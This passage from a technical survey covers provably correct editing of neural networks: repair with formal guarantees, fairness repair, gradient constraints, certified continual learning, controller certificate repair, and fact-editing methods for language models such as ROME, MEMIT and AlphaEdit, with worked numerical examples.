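| APRNN | 5 of 50 | 78.96% | 113 | 20 s |

Among the methods that proved all 50 photographs, PREPARED did the least damage, though training with DL2 came close on accuracy and did better on the fog variants. In a larger classifier with 51.9 million parameters, PREPARED again proved all 50 and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.7 points. But the share of test images with provably stable correct answers fell from 20.5% to 16.8%, so an edit can weaken guarantees elsewhere even when accuracy barely changes.

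Tao and Thakur also edited a 12-layer BERT transformer that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. For each of 66 sentences, they tested whether a verifier could prove that the model's answer stays the same when the numbers representing the sentence shift by up to 0.0001. The verifier could do this for 60 sentences before editing and all 66 after the PREPARED edit, while accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52%. Training with DL2 instead reduced the number of proofs to 52, and APRNN raised it to 61. PREPARED can therefore run on a transformer, but this test required only six new proofs, and for very small regions. Replacing a word usually changes the numbers by far more than 0.0001, so the proofs don't cover rewordings.

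### Training towards a box of safe features

ProRepair (Ma et al., 2025) edits the early layers and leaves the last ones unchanged. The early layers turn an input into a list of features, and the last layers turn the features into scores. The preimage of Q is the set of all feature lists for which the last layers give an allowed output. Because the last layers don't change, the preimage doesn't either, so the edit only has to move the faulty input's features into it.

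Finding the full preimage takes too much computation, so ProRepair looks for one small box inside it, called the proxy box. It starts with a box of radius r around the current features and uses linear bounds to check whether every point in the box gives an allowed output. If the check fails, it moves the centre to the corner where the bounds on the failing constraints are most favourable and repeats the check.

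Suppose an output is allowed when feature h₁ is at least as large as feature h₂. The faulty input has features (1, 3), and r = 0.5:

| Centre of the box | Smallest h₁ − h₂ in the box |
|---|---|
| (1, 3) | −3 |
| (1.5, 2.5) | −2 |
| (2, 2) | −1 |
| (2.5, 1.5) | 0 |

The last box lies entirely in the preimage. Gradient descent then adjusts the early layers to move the input's features towards (2.5, 1.5). Ma and colleagues prove that the output is allowed once the features are within r of the centre. For ordinary Euclidean distance, this follows because no single feature can then be more than r from its target.

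Training uses the distance to the centre of the box because training on the distance to the nearest point can stall just outside the box. As the features approach the surface, the distance to the nearest point shrinks to zero and the training signal fades with it. The distance to the centre is still at least r at the surface. It also exceeds the distance to the box by at most r√s, where s is the number of features, so reducing one also tends to reduce the other.

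A region contains infinitely many inputs, so ProRepair alternates between correcting single points and checking the whole region. It uses linear bounds to pick the input likely to violate the specification most severely. If that input does violate it, ProRepair corrects that point and then bounds the output over the region again. If the bounds still permit a violation, it splits the region in half and continues with both halves. It splits along the input dimension with the largest product of width and estimated effect on the failing constraints.

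Smaller regions have tighter bounds and reveal counterexamples that couldn't be seen with the looser bounds. The process ends when every part has a proof or there are more than 10,000 parts. The guarantee comes entirely from the final check, not from training. The method is therefore sound, but it can stop without finding an edit.

ProRepair corrected all 36 of the faulty aircraft networks, of which APRNN had corrected eight. No edit took more than 21 seconds, and the final number of parts ranged from 22 to 445. ProRepair's success was partly due to a complete verifier. Linear bounds can't settle the hardest cases, so ProRepair called the verifier each time the number of parts doubled. The training and test data for these networks aren't public, and Ma and colleagues didn't measure how the edits changed the advisories elsewhere.

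Ma and colleagues measured side effects on image classifiers. In the traffic-sign network where PRDNN and APRNN had reduced accuracy from 97.6% to below 10%, ProRepair corrected the same number of backdoored images in 1.5 seconds and kept accuracy at 96.7%. It also corrected 88.8% of other images with the trigger, compared with about 12% for APRNN. They attribute the difference to how large changes to the last layers distort the preimage for every class at once. ProRepair also finished in under a second on a region where 16 pixels of a digit could vary, which is the practical limit for APRNN.

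### What intervals lose

ProRepair's final check bounds a network whose weights are already fixed. Tighter bounds are harder to use in an editor that solves for the weights directly, because the bounds must stay linear in the unknowns. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2025) achieve this for the last layer. Their method, ProF, enforces individual fairness, meaning that people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender, race or age should receive the same decision.

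Their example has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

The decision is positive when y ≥ 0, and here it should be positive everywhere. Interval analysis bounds each unit separately, ignoring the correlation between them. Each unit can reach 14, so the analysis gives −1.8 as the lowest output. But one unit reaches 14 only when x₂ = 1 and the other only when x₂ = −1. Their sum never exceeds 16, so the lowest true output is −0.6.

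Symbolic bounds preserve part of the correlation by limiting each unit with a formula in the inputs instead of a number. A straight line above the ReLU gives

h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2 and h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2

When the two are added, x₂ cancels and the sum is at most 1.4x₁ + 8.4, which reaches 19.6. The tighter the limit, the less the last layer has to change:

| Limits | Largest h₁ + h₂ | Lowest output before the edit | Smallest total weight change |
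|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 28 | −1.8 | 0.129 |
| Symbolic bounds | 19.6 | −0.96 | 0.098 |
| True range | 16 | −0.6 | 0.075 |

The symbolic limits create a new difficulty for the solver. The worst point in a box is easy to write down for unknown weights, as the single-unit example showed, but the symbolic limits describe a polytope with slanted sides, and its worst corner depends on the weights. ProF avoids searching for that corner by using duality. For given weights C, the lowest output over the polytope Ap ≤ D satisfies

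min C·p = max −λ·D, where Aᵀλ = −C and λ ≥ 0

On the right, the weights appear only in C and never multiply another unknown. Any λ that satisfies the conditions gives a valid lower bound, so the solver can choose the weights and λ together. Fairness allows the decision to be either positive for everyone in a group of similar people or negative for everyone, so ProF needs one binary variable per group.

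Before this step, ProF trains the earlier layers to narrow the ranges of the features. This doesn't guarantee fairness, but it leaves less for the last layer to correct.

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. Each edit had to guarantee fairness around 100 chosen people, and every edit succeeded. Average accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points. They also drew 100,000 random inputs per test and counted those for which changing a protected attribute could change the decision. The average share of such inputs fell from 4.79% to 0.33%. The abstract reports this relative drop as "93.16% on the entire input space", but the guarantee covers only the groups around the 100 chosen people.

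The drop is still good evidence that the edit helps beyond those groups, since the best rival achieved 72.67%. Four programs that search for unfair decisions also found 84% to 95% fewer of them after the edit.

When only gender may vary, each group is so small that running the network on every member would prove fairness without any bounds. Bounds become necessary when other attributes can vary continuously. Ma and colleagues also tested looser definitions of similarity, such as allowing working hours to differ by up to one hour a week. ProF again met every fairness requirement around the chosen people.

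### Why bounds rarely prove equality

Loose bounds are usually too weak to prove that a network equals a designed function, even though they can be enough when the allowed range is wide. For example, let g(x) = x on [0, 1], and suppose the network already computes N'(x) = x. Intervals place both functions between 0 and 1, so they show only that N' − g lies between −1 and 1, although it is 0 everywhere.

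An editor that relied on these intervals would make the network worse. To prove |N' − g| ≤ ε, it would need to bound N' above by ε and below by 1 − ε, which is impossible if ε < 1/2. At ε = 1/2, only the constant function 1/2 passes, so the editor would replace a perfect network with that constant.

Splitting the region into k equal parts lowers the interval bound on the difference to 1/k, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes 100 parts. With five inputs, splitting the range of each into 100 gives ten billion parts. No finite number of parts brings the bound to zero.

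Symbolic bounds solve this example. The upper and lower bounds on both functions are x, so the difference between the functions is x − x = 0. More generally, symbolic bounds describe the network exactly whenever each unit is either active throughout the region or inactive throughout it.

A unit that switches inside the region leaves a gap. If its weighted sum runs from −a to b, the closest parallel lines above and below the ReLU are

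ab/(a + b)

apart. For two separate copies of ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], symbolic bounds therefore prove only that the copies differ by at most 1/2. Cutting the interval at 0 removes the gap, because each copy is then affine on both halves.

The gap reaches zero only if a cut falls exactly on the kink. If the kink is at 1/3 and the editor keeps halving [0, 1], one part always has the kink strictly inside it, and the gap there is 2/9 of that part's width. After ten halvings the gap is about 0.0002, which is small enough for most tolerances. Cutting where the units switch would give exact equality, but it would require enumerating the linear regions, which these methods were meant to avoid.

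Some exact constraints on a network's output are easier to enforce than equality with a designed function. Suppose the last layer computes Wh + b and its outputs must satisfy a fixed linear equation C(Wh + b) = 0. An editor can choose W and b so that CW = 0 and Cb = 0. The equation then holds for every h, even if the bounds on h are loose.

Tao and Thakur test PREPARED on laws of this kind, with a network that predicts slow flow in the Earth's mantle on a 31 × 31 grid. The first law, conservation of mass, requires the velocity field to have zero divergence, which is a linear equation on a grid. The second is that no material may cross the border. They train the network normally, then impose both laws on every weighted average of the training inputs.

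| | Normal training | After the edit | Reference simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in conservation of mass | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Error at the border | 0.59 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Relative prediction error | 0.26% | 0.50% | – |

The edited network conserves mass as exactly as the simulation that produced its training data. It satisfies the border condition less precisely, and its predictions of the flow became somewhat less accurate.

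### Constraining slopes

An engineer may also need to limit how quickly the output changes. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) presents ProGrad, which enforces linear constraints on a network's gradient at chosen inputs. Like APRNN, it fixes which units are active at each chosen input. The gradient is then a product of weight matrices with the inactive units removed. If only one layer's weights may change, the gradient is linear in those weights. The biases don't appear in the gradient, but changing them helps keep units active or inactive as required.

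In the two-unit network, let w₁ and w₂ be the weights from x into the hidden units. At x = 0.5 only the first unit is active, so the slope is −w₁. At x = 1.5 both are active and the slope is w₂ − w₁. Requiring a slope of at least −0.8 at x = 0.5 means w₁ ≤ 0.8, a single linear inequality.

One test uses the function sin x − x cos x on [0, 3π], whose slope always lies between −x and x. A network trained on both the values and the slopes broke these limits at 4.3% of the tested points. After the ProGrad edit, it broke them at none of those points and had a lower error. Tao and Thakur also edited Llama 3 and Qwen 3 language models to control the results of Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the answer. In practice, the method averages gradients at finitely many points along a path, so ProGrad can constrain the gradient at every point used.

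The guarantee holds only at chosen inputs, and Tao and Thakur leave whole regions to future work. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within a linear region, so a gradient constraint at an interior point holds throughout that region. If an editor also fixed the output there, it would determine the network's affine function on the region. Matching the value and slope of an affine g at one interior point would therefore make N' equal g on the whole region. The editor would still have to control how far the region extends, which requires conditions on the units at other inputs too.

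## Guaranteeing that earlier behaviour survives the next edit

Each proof described so far covers one network with one list of weights, so it no longer applies once the next edit changes those weights. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) presents a way to retrain a verified network that keeps its proved properties for as long as possible. Other researchers prove a property in advance for a set of weights, so the proof also covers any later edit that keeps the weights inside that set.

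### One network, some network, every network

Let T be a set of weight lists that includes the network's current weights θ. Verification, editing and preservation then make three different statements about the same region P and allowed outputs Q:

| Task | Statement |
|---|---|
| Verification | for the given θ, for all x in P, N(x; θ) lies in Q |
| Editing | there is a θ such that, for all x in P, N(x; θ) lies in Q |
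| Preservation | for all θ in T, for all x in P, N(x; θ) lies in Q |

The preservation statement holds for any training data and any algorithm used to make the next edit, as long as the new weights lie in T.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) studied this statement in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a probability distribution, so a proof about a single draw is of little use. They considered the set of networks in which every weight differs from its mean by at most ε, and wrote the safety question as a system of constraints. Any solution contains an input on which some network in the set is unsafe, so if the system has no solution, every network in the set is safe on every input in the region. They also proposed moving the mean weights back into the safe set after each training step, as the methods below do.

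### How a promise uses up the room for learning

Take the network f(x) = wx + b on P = [0, 1], with the requirement f(x) ≥ 0 and the starting weights w = 1 and b = 0.5. The graph is a straight line, so it is enough to check its ends, where the requirement becomes b ≥ 0 and w + b ≥ 0. If both weights may fall by up to r, these conditions become

0.5 − r ≥ 0 and 1.5 − 2r ≥ 0

The first allows r up to 0.5 and the second up to 0.75. The largest equal-sided box centred on the starting weights therefore has half-width 0.5, with w between 0.5 and 1.5 and b between 0 and 1. Edits that stay inside this box need no new proof.

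Suppose further training would set w = 0.2 and b = −0.3, making the output negative at x = 0. Moving each weight to the nearest value in its interval gives w = 0.5 and b = 0, which is safe. The box also blocks some harmless edits. For example, w = 0.2 and b = 0.3 meet the requirement, but the same rule would raise w to 0.5.

Asking for more usually shrinks the box:

| Requirement | Largest half-width |
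|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 on [0, 1] | 0.5 |
| f(x) ≥ 0 on [−0.2, 1] | 0.25 |
| f(x) ≥ 0 on [−0.5, 1] | 0 |
| f(x) ≥ 0.2 on [0, 1] | 0.3 |
| f(x) within 0.1 of x + 0.5 on [0, 1] | 0.05 |
| f(x) = x + 0.5 on [0, 1] | 0 |

A larger region doesn't always require a smaller box. Extending P to [0, 10] leaves the half-width at 0.5, because w stays positive throughout the box and the lowest output is still at x = 0.

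Exact equality at two points determines both w and b, so neither can change in this network. A bigger network keeps some freedom, for instance in the weights into a unit that stays inactive on all of P. Using sets of parameters that are not boxes can also help. If only f(1) = 1.5 must be preserved, any w and b that add up to 1.5 will work. Those pairs form a line, which contains no box of positive width. Null-space edits of language models move weights along directions of this kind.

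### Searching for a large box

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call a safe set of weights a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set T that contains the current weights and satisfies

for all θ' in T, E[φ(θ', x, y)] ≤ δ

Here φ scores how badly the network does on an input x with correct answer y, E is the average over the data of an earlier task, and δ is the highest average the editor will accept. This guarantee is weaker than the preservation statement in the table because it averages over inputs. If φ counts errors and δ is 0.1, every network in T gets at least 90% of the old task right, but an edit can change which inputs it gets wrong.

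The current weights alone form a valid domain, but it forbids all learning, so the aim is to find a larger one. Searching over sets of every shape is intractable. For this reason, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) had already used boxes, which restrict each weight to an interval, in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. Even finding where two arbitrary safe sets overlap is NP-hard, but the overlap of two boxes can be found by intersecting their intervals one weight at a time. Wołczyk and colleagues placed each new task's box inside the boxes of all earlier tasks, accepting that learning could not use safe weights outside the boxes.

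Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues treat the two ends of every weight's interval as unknowns and look for the box that maximises

size(T) + λ(δ − U(T))

where U(T) is an upper limit on the average score anywhere in the box. Gradient steps widen the intervals. When U(T) exceeds δ, the multiplier λ grows, and the penalty pushes the intervals back.

The limit U(T) comes from interval bounds, with the input fixed and the weights varying. For each example, the method takes the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the right class still has the highest score, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. The search uses the probability of the right class because accuracy changes in steps of whole examples and so gives no useful gradient. The final certificate uses accuracy itself.

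During later training, any weight that leaves its interval is reset to the nearest endpoint, as in the example above. With several old tasks, the weights must stay within the overlap of all the boxes, and this overlap can only shrink as tasks are added. If the editor has kept some old data, a new search around the current weights can recover some room for them to change.

*InTAct* (2025) uses intervals to bound how far each layer's output can drift over the range of features that earlier tasks produced, and adds that drift to the training loss as a penalty. The bound covers every feature vector in the range, but the drift is only as small as training makes the penalty, whereas a box of allowed weights rules out unsafe weights from the start.

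Since the editor has only a sample of the old task's data, the guarantee also needs a statistical margin. For scores between 0 and 1, N independent examples and a failure probability β, the average over the sample must be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039, so guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% requires a worst-case error of at most 6.1% on the sample. The formula assumes that the examples were not used to choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out examples, but their pseudocode uses the same task data for training and for the box search. The full guarantee therefore requires computing the final certificate on fresh data.

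### The largest box is not the most useful one

If the two half-widths may differ in the example of f(x) = wx + b, the box with the largest area has w between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, an area of 2. Suppose a new task requires an output of at most −0.2 at x = 2. No network in this box meets this requirement, because neither w nor b can be negative. A box with w between −0.4 and 2.4 and b between 0.4 and 0.6 has an area of only 0.56 but protects the old requirement equally well. It also contains a network that meets the new requirement, since w = −0.4 and b = 0.4 give an output of −0.4 at x = 2.

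Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice. The box kept growing as their search continued, but the boxes that allowed the best learning appeared early. The search tends to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while leaving the weights that matter for the next task almost fixed. They therefore save boxes along the way and choose among them during later training.

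In one test, a small network learned to tell two handwritten digits apart and then had to learn two more, without being told which pair an image came from. With an ordinary box, its accuracy on the new pair was 20%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used a sample of the new task's data to find the weights that mattered least for it, and froze 82.5% of all weights. This left more of the error budget for the rest, and accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. Freezing 95% left too few weights to train, and accuracy fell to 7% or less. Without data from the new task, the best result was 39%. If an editor can't anticipate the next edit, the guarantee may therefore hold but leave the network little ability to learn.

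The computation is practical for a network of this size. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 seconds for the method of Wołczyk and colleagues.

### Why deeper networks get smaller boxes

Part of the shrinkage in deep networks is real. Consider a chain of L layers with one unit each, in which every weight is 1, the input is 1 and the output must stay at or above 0.5. If every weight can fall by r, the lowest output is (1 − r)ᴸ, so the largest half-width is

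r = 1 − 0.5^(1/L)

This is 0.5 for one layer, 0.13 for five and 0.07 for ten. A better bounding method could not enlarge these boxes, because small changes actually compound.

Interval bounds, which ignore how units vary together, shrink the box further. Suppose a unit h has an incoming weight between 1 − r and 1 + r. Two later units copy h, and the output is 1 plus one copy minus the other. The output is always 1, but interval bounds put its lowest value at 1 − 2r. If the output must be at least 0.5, the method limits r to 0.25, although this weight can't affect the output. The method also assumes the worst weights for each example separately, even though the network uses the same weights for every example.

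Changes to early layers pass through more of these steps than changes to late ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network the early layers can become effectively frozen. Their tests on larger models avoid this problem by certifying only the end of the network. For colour photographs, they trained the image classifier ResNet18 on the first task and then changed only the small classifier on top of it. For hate speech, embedding models from OpenAI and other companies turned text into fixed lists of numbers, and the box covered a single linear layer that classified those lists. The box gave useful lower limits on accuracy on the original dataset after training on five others. These guarantees cover only the linear layer and hold only while the embedding model stays the same.

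### Policies that stay safe while they learn

An average is poorly suited to safety rules that must never fail. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the same kind of box to protect every input on a finite list. Its networks are reinforcement-learning policies, which score the available actions in each state and learn from rewards. In one test, Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into the holes.

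The engineer supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead straight into an unsafe state. SafeAdapt lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe, then searches for a box of weights in which the policy's highest-scoring action is safe in all of them. The choice of a single best action has no useful gradient, so the search uses the total probability p that the policy gives to safe actions. In a state with M safe actions, the best action is certainly safe if

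p > M/(1 + M)

With two safe actions, for example, the threshold is 2/3. If p exceeds it, at least one safe action has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3.

Raising p alone would not guarantee a safe choice. If the first two of three actions are safe, probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 give p = 0.60, and the policy picks a safe action. Probabilities of 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raise p to 0.61, but the policy picks the unsafe action. The threshold also rejects some safe policies. For example, a policy that gives 0.25 to the only safe action and 0.1875 to each of four unsafe ones picks the safe action but fails the test.

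The policy then learns a new task, and after each update any weight outside its interval is moved back into it. Anisimov and colleagues prove that the policy stays safe on the old task at every step. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, a safe action in every listed state, a starting policy that passes the threshold, and an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action. It doesn't require a complete model of how actions change the state, because the engineer's rule already contains the information the proof needs.

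They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that were important for the old task. On a 4 × 4 Frozen Lake, the new task moved the holes:

| Training on the new map | Old map: listed states with a safe action | Old map: runs without a fall | Old map: reward | New map: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
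| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Errors in a few states were enough to make most runs fail. Here the guarantee did not reduce success on the new map, though the task was easier because the network's input included which map it was on. On a different 8 × 8 layout, success on the new map fell to 88%, compared with 100% for both of the other methods.

The guarantee covers safety but not reward. In a second game, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, without being told which task it faces. After learning a new layout, the SafeAdapt policy still had a safe action in every listed state of the old layout, but its reward on the old layout fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after unrestricted training. All three methods avoided the poisoned apples in every test run, so the proof made a difference only in states that these runs didn't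 reach.

Both games have few enough states to list, and the networks have two hidden layers of at most 256 units each. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states to future work, along with how the size of the box depends on the network's architecture.

### Repairing a safety certificate around a new obstacle

SafeAdapt assumes the old safety rule stays the same. Lv, Wang and colleagues consider a controller that already has a safety proof when a new obstacle appears (*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, 2026). They preserve the proof by restricting where the edit applies rather than which weights it may use.

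Their proofs rest on a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state, such as a vehicle's position and speed. B must be at most 0 at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe state. At every other state x, the state x' one time step later must satisfy

B(x') ≤ λB(x), with λ between 0 and 1

A run starts with B at or below 0, and this rule keeps it there. Since B is positive at every unsafe state, the system never reaches one. In this work, B is a neural network separate from the controller.

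The old certificate doesn't have to be positive on the new obstacle, so it may no longer prove safety. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside, they use a new certificate C, multiplied by a positive constant α, and a new controller if necessary. Two conditions join the pieces:

- On entering the box, α times the highest C just after the crossing must be at most λ times the lowest B just before it.
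- On leaving, the highest B just after the crossing must be at most αλ' times the lowest C just before it, where λ' is the constant for the box.

Suppose both constants are 0.9. If B is at least −1 just before entry and C is at most −0.3 just after, the entry condition requires α to be at least 3. If C is at least −0.5 just before exit and B is at most −2 just after, the exit condition requires α to be at most about 4.4, so α = 4 satisfies both. If B could be as high as −1 after the exit, α could be at most 2.2, which conflicts with the entry condition. The system would still be safe, because the certificate stays negative throughout. The interface conditions are therefore sound but can reject valid repairs.

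To find C, the method first keeps the controller fixed and uses a linear program, like that of Sotoudeh and Thakur, to solve for only the last layer of an existing certificate. It imposes the conditions with a margin on a grid of states, and a limit on how fast the functions can change ensures that the conditions also hold between grid points. If this step fails, the method adjusts the controller too. As a last resort, it retrains both the controller and the certificate inside the box.

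Lv and colleagues added five obstacles in turn to each of four simulated systems, and their local repair method restored the guarantee every time. Retraining the whole controller and certificate succeeded within two hours on only three of the systems, and only for the first obstacle. In those three cases, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average, ranging from about 3 to 26 times. After all five obstacles, the repaired controllers' reward was on average 16.2% lower than that of the originals.

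The size of the box mattered a great deal. By default it extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on every side. For the third obstacle, Lv and colleagues scaled this margin up and down:

| Scale of the margin | B1 | B2 | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| 0.8 | failed | failed | 8 s | 11 s |
| 1.0 | 11 s | 9 s | 12 s | 15 s |
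| 1.2 | 17 s | 13 s | 95 s | 160 s |
| 1.4 | 92 s | 95 s | retrained locally | retrained locally |

B1 and B2 are two small nonlinear control problems. Repair failed on all four systems at a box scale of 0.6, worked on two at 0.8 and worked on all four at 1.0. The failures are timeouts, so a repair may still exist in the smaller boxes. They probably occurred because a tight box leaves the system too little space to turn away from the obstacle. Here the box is the region that the edit may change, so enlarging it helps until the extra grid points require too much computation. With weight boxes, by contrast, a larger protected region leaves less room to learn.

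Earlier repairs survive later ones because each repair changes the controller and the certificate only in its own box. The proof assumes that the system can't move directly from one repaired box into another, and Lv and colleagues suggest treating obstacles that are too close together as a single obstacle.

They certify that the whole controlled system never reaches an old or new unsafe state on any run from a permitted starting state. The proof doesn't fix the controller's output at any state, so inside a box the repaired controller can choose quite different actions from the original, as long as the resulting runs avoid the obstacles. The proof also depends on an accurate model of how the system moves and on sensors that locate the obstacle correctly, neither of which a guarantee about the network's function alone would need.

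## Editing language models: exact at stored vectors, tested elsewhere

The largest language models have more than a trillion weights, and few methods for editing language models offer proofs about the whole model. Exceptions include PREPARED's edit of BERT, with a proof that covered only tiny shifts in the numbers representing a sentence, and the certified edits of small transformers. The best-known methods instead solve an equation for a single layer. They can set exactly what that layer outputs for a stored internal vector, but only tests show what the model then writes.

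### How ROME rewrites a fact

Suppose we want a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". In each layer of a transformer, a feed-forward block processes the vector of each token (a word or part of a word) separately. The block's last step multiplies a list of activations k by a weight matrix W. ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats this step as a lookup, with k as the key and Wk as the value.

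ROME reads the key k* at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". It then uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Rome" when v* replaces the block's output at that token. The remaining step is to find a new matrix that maps k* to v*.

Many matrices do this, and ROME picks the one that changes the outputs for ordinary keys least on average. If δ is the change to one row of W, that row's output for a key k changes by δ·k. The average square of this change is δ·Cδ, where C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text.

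Take keys with two coordinates and C = diag(2, 1), so that ordinary keys are larger along the first coordinate. Let k* = (1, 1), let the old row be (0, 0), and let the new output be 3. ROME has to choose a row (a, b) that minimises

2a² + b² subject to a + b = 3

Substituting b = 3 − a and setting the derivative 6a − 6 to zero gives a = 1 and b = 2. The new row, (1, 2), puts the larger weight on the coordinate that ordinary keys use less, and its average squared change is 6. Splitting the change equally, as (1.5, 1.5), would also output 3 at k*, but the average squared change would be 6.75.

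The same reasoning works for any size of matrix. At the minimum, Cδ must be proportional to k*, so δ is proportional to C⁻¹k*, and the condition at k* fixes the scale:

δ = e · C⁻¹k* / (k*·C⁻¹k*)

Here e is the gap between the new value and the old output. The edited row now equals its target at k*, at least in exact arithmetic. (Many language models store weights in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, which can round each one by up to about 0.4%.)

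At a distance r from k*, the output differs from 3 by at most √5·r (about 2.24r), because the row (1, 2) has length √5. The edit leaves the output unchanged only for keys orthogonal to (1, 2), such as (2, −1). At (2, 0), for example, the output changes from 0 to 2. ROME keeps such changes small on average but does not limit the change for any particular key.

### From the key to the text

The bound of 2.24r is a region guarantee over keys inside the model. The derivation doesn't show how far a rewording moves the key, so an editor can't tell which sentences the bound covers. Later layers also combine the new value with the rest of the prompt, and an output close to v* may still lead to a different word.

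The stored key may not belong to any real prompt, because ROME averages the key over several versions of the prompt with different text before it, so that the edit depends less on context. If two versions have the keys (1.2, 1.1) and (0.8, 0.9), their average is (1, 1). The edited row then outputs 3.4 for one version and 2.6 for the other, which average to the target of 3 although neither equals it.

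Running the edited model on a finite list of prompts shows whether the edit works on those prompts, but people can ask about a fact in far more ways than anyone will list.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) studies how wording changes the key. Diffusion language models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. In a left-to-right model, the subject's vector, and therefore the key, can depend only on the subject and the text before it. In the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, the first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation ("is in the city of") into the subject's vector. When Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend only to those words, 84% of that layer's effect on recall remained. Queries about a single fact therefore produce keys spread over a region, while an edit fitted to one sentence targets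 one point.

Their editor, Multi-View Edit, hides different parts of the statement, averages the resulting keys, and searches for one value that gives the right answer in all views. It writes this value with the ROME formula, then adds a second edit so that the model can also recall the subject from the object. On the original statements, the edited models were right at least 97.6% of the time. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B, whereas published editors for left-to-right models gain less than three points.

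The editor did worse on natural questions. Of the free-form answers that were wrong before the edit, only 32.5% in one model and 44.6% in the other became at least partly correct. Although the editor is designed to cover a region of keys, it fits an average over sampled views, and no bound connects those views to the questions people ask.

### Writing many facts at once

An exact edit can break an earlier one. After the first edit the row is (1, 2), so the key (1, 0) gives 1 where it used to give 0. Using ROME to restore that 0 changes the row to (0, 2). The second edit is exact, but the first fact's key, (1, 1), now gives 2 instead of 3.

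Solving for all the facts together avoids this as long as their keys are linearly independent. A row with two weights can satisfy two such conditions, but not a third that conflicts with them. For example, no row can map (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 0 and also map (1, 1) to 3, because (1, 1) is the sum of the other two keys and so must map to 0.

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published later in 2022, accepts small errors so that it can write thousands of facts. It minimises the squared errors on the new facts plus λ times the average squared change on ordinary keys. For the single fact above and λ = 1, this means minimising

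(a + b − 3)² + 2a² + b²

The solution is the row (0.6, 1.2), which outputs 1.8 at k*, only 60% of the way to the target of 3. With λ = 0.1 the output is about 2.81, and it approaches 3 only as λ approaches zero. MEMIT therefore does not match the target exactly, even at the stored key.

MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers. With three layers, the first update is meant to close a third of the gap, the second to close half of what is left, and the third to close the rest. This keeps the change in each matrix small, but edits to the earlier layers alter the keys that reach the later ones.

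### Leaving sampled keys alone

AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues, 2025) prioritizes preservation. It collects keys from ordinary text, finds the directions orthogonal to all of them (the null space of the sampled keys), and changes the matrix only along those directions.

Suppose every sampled key has a second coordinate of zero. The change (0, 3) then maps (1, 1) to 3 and every sampled key to 0. It also maps any weighted sum of sampled keys to 0, so the old and new layers agree on the whole subspace spanned by those keys. If all the keys that a text produces at the edited layer lie in this subspace, the layer's output is the same as before, and the model's output for that text cannot change. ROME doesn't provide this guarantee, because its edit may slightly change the layer's output for every sampled key.

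In the earlier example with C = diag(2, 1), ordinary keys use both coordinates, so the null space contains only zero and AlphaEdit could not edit at all. Large samples of real keys leave few directions completely unused either. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, the average squared size of the sampled keys along it, falls below a small cutoff. Preservation then becomes approximate. If μ is the cutoff and L the length of the change to a row, the average squared change on the sampled keys is at most

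μL²

With C = diag(2, 0.01) and a cutoff of 0.02, AlphaEdit may use the second coordinate. The change (0, 3) typically disturbs the sampled keys' outputs by 0.3 (the square root of 0.01 × 3²), which is a tenth of the intended change. ROME's formula gives almost the same edit, (0.015, 2.985), with almost the same disturbance. For a single fact, the projection therefore adds little once the cutoff is above zero. It helps more over a long series of edits, because it keeps all of them away from the directions that ordinary text uses most. AlphaEdit also adds a separate penalty for disturbing facts that it wrote earlier.

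AlphaEdit also stores the new fact only approximately. Within the allowed directions, it balances the error at the new key against the size of the change, much as MEMIT does.

### Replacing the output inside a ball

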